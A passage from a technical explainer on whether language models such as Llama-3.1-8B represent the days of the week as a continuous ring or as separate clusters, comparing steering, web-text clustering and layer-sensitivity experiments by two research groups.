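| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| In a random direction off the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |
| In the off-ring direction that separates early from late | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

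The changes should be the same size because a large enough change in almost any direction would disrupt the output. The random direction is a weak control because, in thousands of dimensions, it will barely overlap with anything the model uses. The early–late direction is more informative because it shows that the prompts can reveal a change in time and that the model stores the time somewhere else.

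They repeated the experiment at every layer from 2 to 28, so the null result doesn't depend on the choice of one layer. They had selected 12 sentence openings from 32 candidates using only the model's unaltered predictions. They dropped openings that strongly favoured one hour because that preference would have made any effect harder to see.

### Matched contexts in web text

Testing a few meanings can't rule out that other activations fall in the gaps between them. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected almost 50,000 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week. Once they subtracted the shared effect of context, as described in the section on circular statistics, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

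This control subtracts any shift that a context applies equally to all seven days, but it would not remove a rotation, such as "late on" moving every day towards the next one. If the remaining scatter is equal in all directions, it corresponds to about 9° around the ring, far less than the gap between neighbouring days.

The test can miss some intermediate meanings. At the token for the day, the model has processed only the text up to that point, so it can't distinguish "Monday night" from "Monday". All the excerpts ended in the name of a day, which excludes words such as "weekend", the one word that Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. The results are strong evidence that the names of the days form clusters, but weaker evidence that nothing can lie between them.

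Uncertainty moves activations towards the centre, as described earlier, so it doesn't fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues found this in six sets of prompts that expressed uncertainty in different ways, including odds and percentages.

### Smooth steering near the output

The main evidence for a continuous ring comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took activations from layer 28 at the last token. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve and recorded the probability of each answer.

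Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words. To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers drew a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the sets are identical. The distance from this output curve, added up along each path, was 0.34 for curved steering and 0.93 for straight steering. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09.

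The two methods also differed in that straight steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering changed only 64 principal components. This shouldn't matter for days, because activations from 49 prompts vary in at most 48 directions. It could matter for the questions about people's ages, which used 909 prompts.

A larger problem is that the curve passes exactly through the average for every day. A path along it from Monday to Thursday must pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, so it would produce those answers in order even if the days were seven unrelated clusters. Unrelated clusters could also produce the correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves. If the clusters were equidistant in both spaces, the steps from one day to the next would all be the same length on each curve, and the correlation would be almost perfect.

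Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting path was closer to the activation curve than the straight line was (for days, an R² of 0.77 against 0.42). This is better evidence, because the search didn't use the activation curve. But the chosen outputs again included every day, which would draw the path towards the average activations for those days.

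Their experiment with a small video model uses a variable with intermediate values, which days of the week lack. The model predicts the next frame as a car drives up and down a hill, and the researchers could observe the car at positions all along the track. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering in a straight line blurred it and then made it jump. Surprisingly, the curve was closed, because the model represented the wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other as next to each other. Position on a track isn't cyclic, so even a real loop doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is.

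Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simple concepts with a known order, and that the model's answers were the concepts themselves. They also looked only at the next token and didn't steer quantities the model uses in the middle of a calculation.

### Steps in the earlier layers

Gupta and colleagues argue that steering looks smooth at layer 28 because so little of the network remains after it. Near the output, the model turns activations into scores fairly directly, so moving gradually from one state to another changes the probabilities gradually, whether or not the points in between mean anything.

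They repeated the experiment on the same questions but steered the token for the day at layer 2. The output now moved in steps, changing little near each day and quickly between days. The two experiments differ in both layer and token, which is hard to avoid because steering the last token had no effect before layer 18, and steering the token for the day stopped working by layer 22.

The main experiments used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," because a question whose answer is a day might force the model to choose one. The names of days had only about 2 percent of the next-token probability in these sentences, compared with 74 percent in the questions, but the steps still appeared.

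They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a small change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found that networks are less sensitive around the activations they normally produce. Sensitivity around the ring had seven minima, one at each day, and these extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive three models were between the days than at them:

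| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The difference is large along the ring but modest in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring. The random direction is a control for whether the space between days is unusual in general. That space is unusual in Llama and Mistral, but only by 9 and 25 percent, respectively.

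Another possibility is that the seven minima merely reflect the seven words the model can output. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names of the days from the output, the steps became much smaller but didn't disappear. The words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to days.

The steps don't prove that the representation itself is discrete. Later layers could receive a continuous angle and round it to the nearest day, and the contrast between days and gaps did grow from layer to layer. The web text is better evidence because it shows which activations the model actually produces. Gupta and colleagues also accept that nobody knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations, and that high sensitivity between days could partly result from how they drew the curve. They tested only the seven days of the week and leave continuous concepts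 such as colour for later work.
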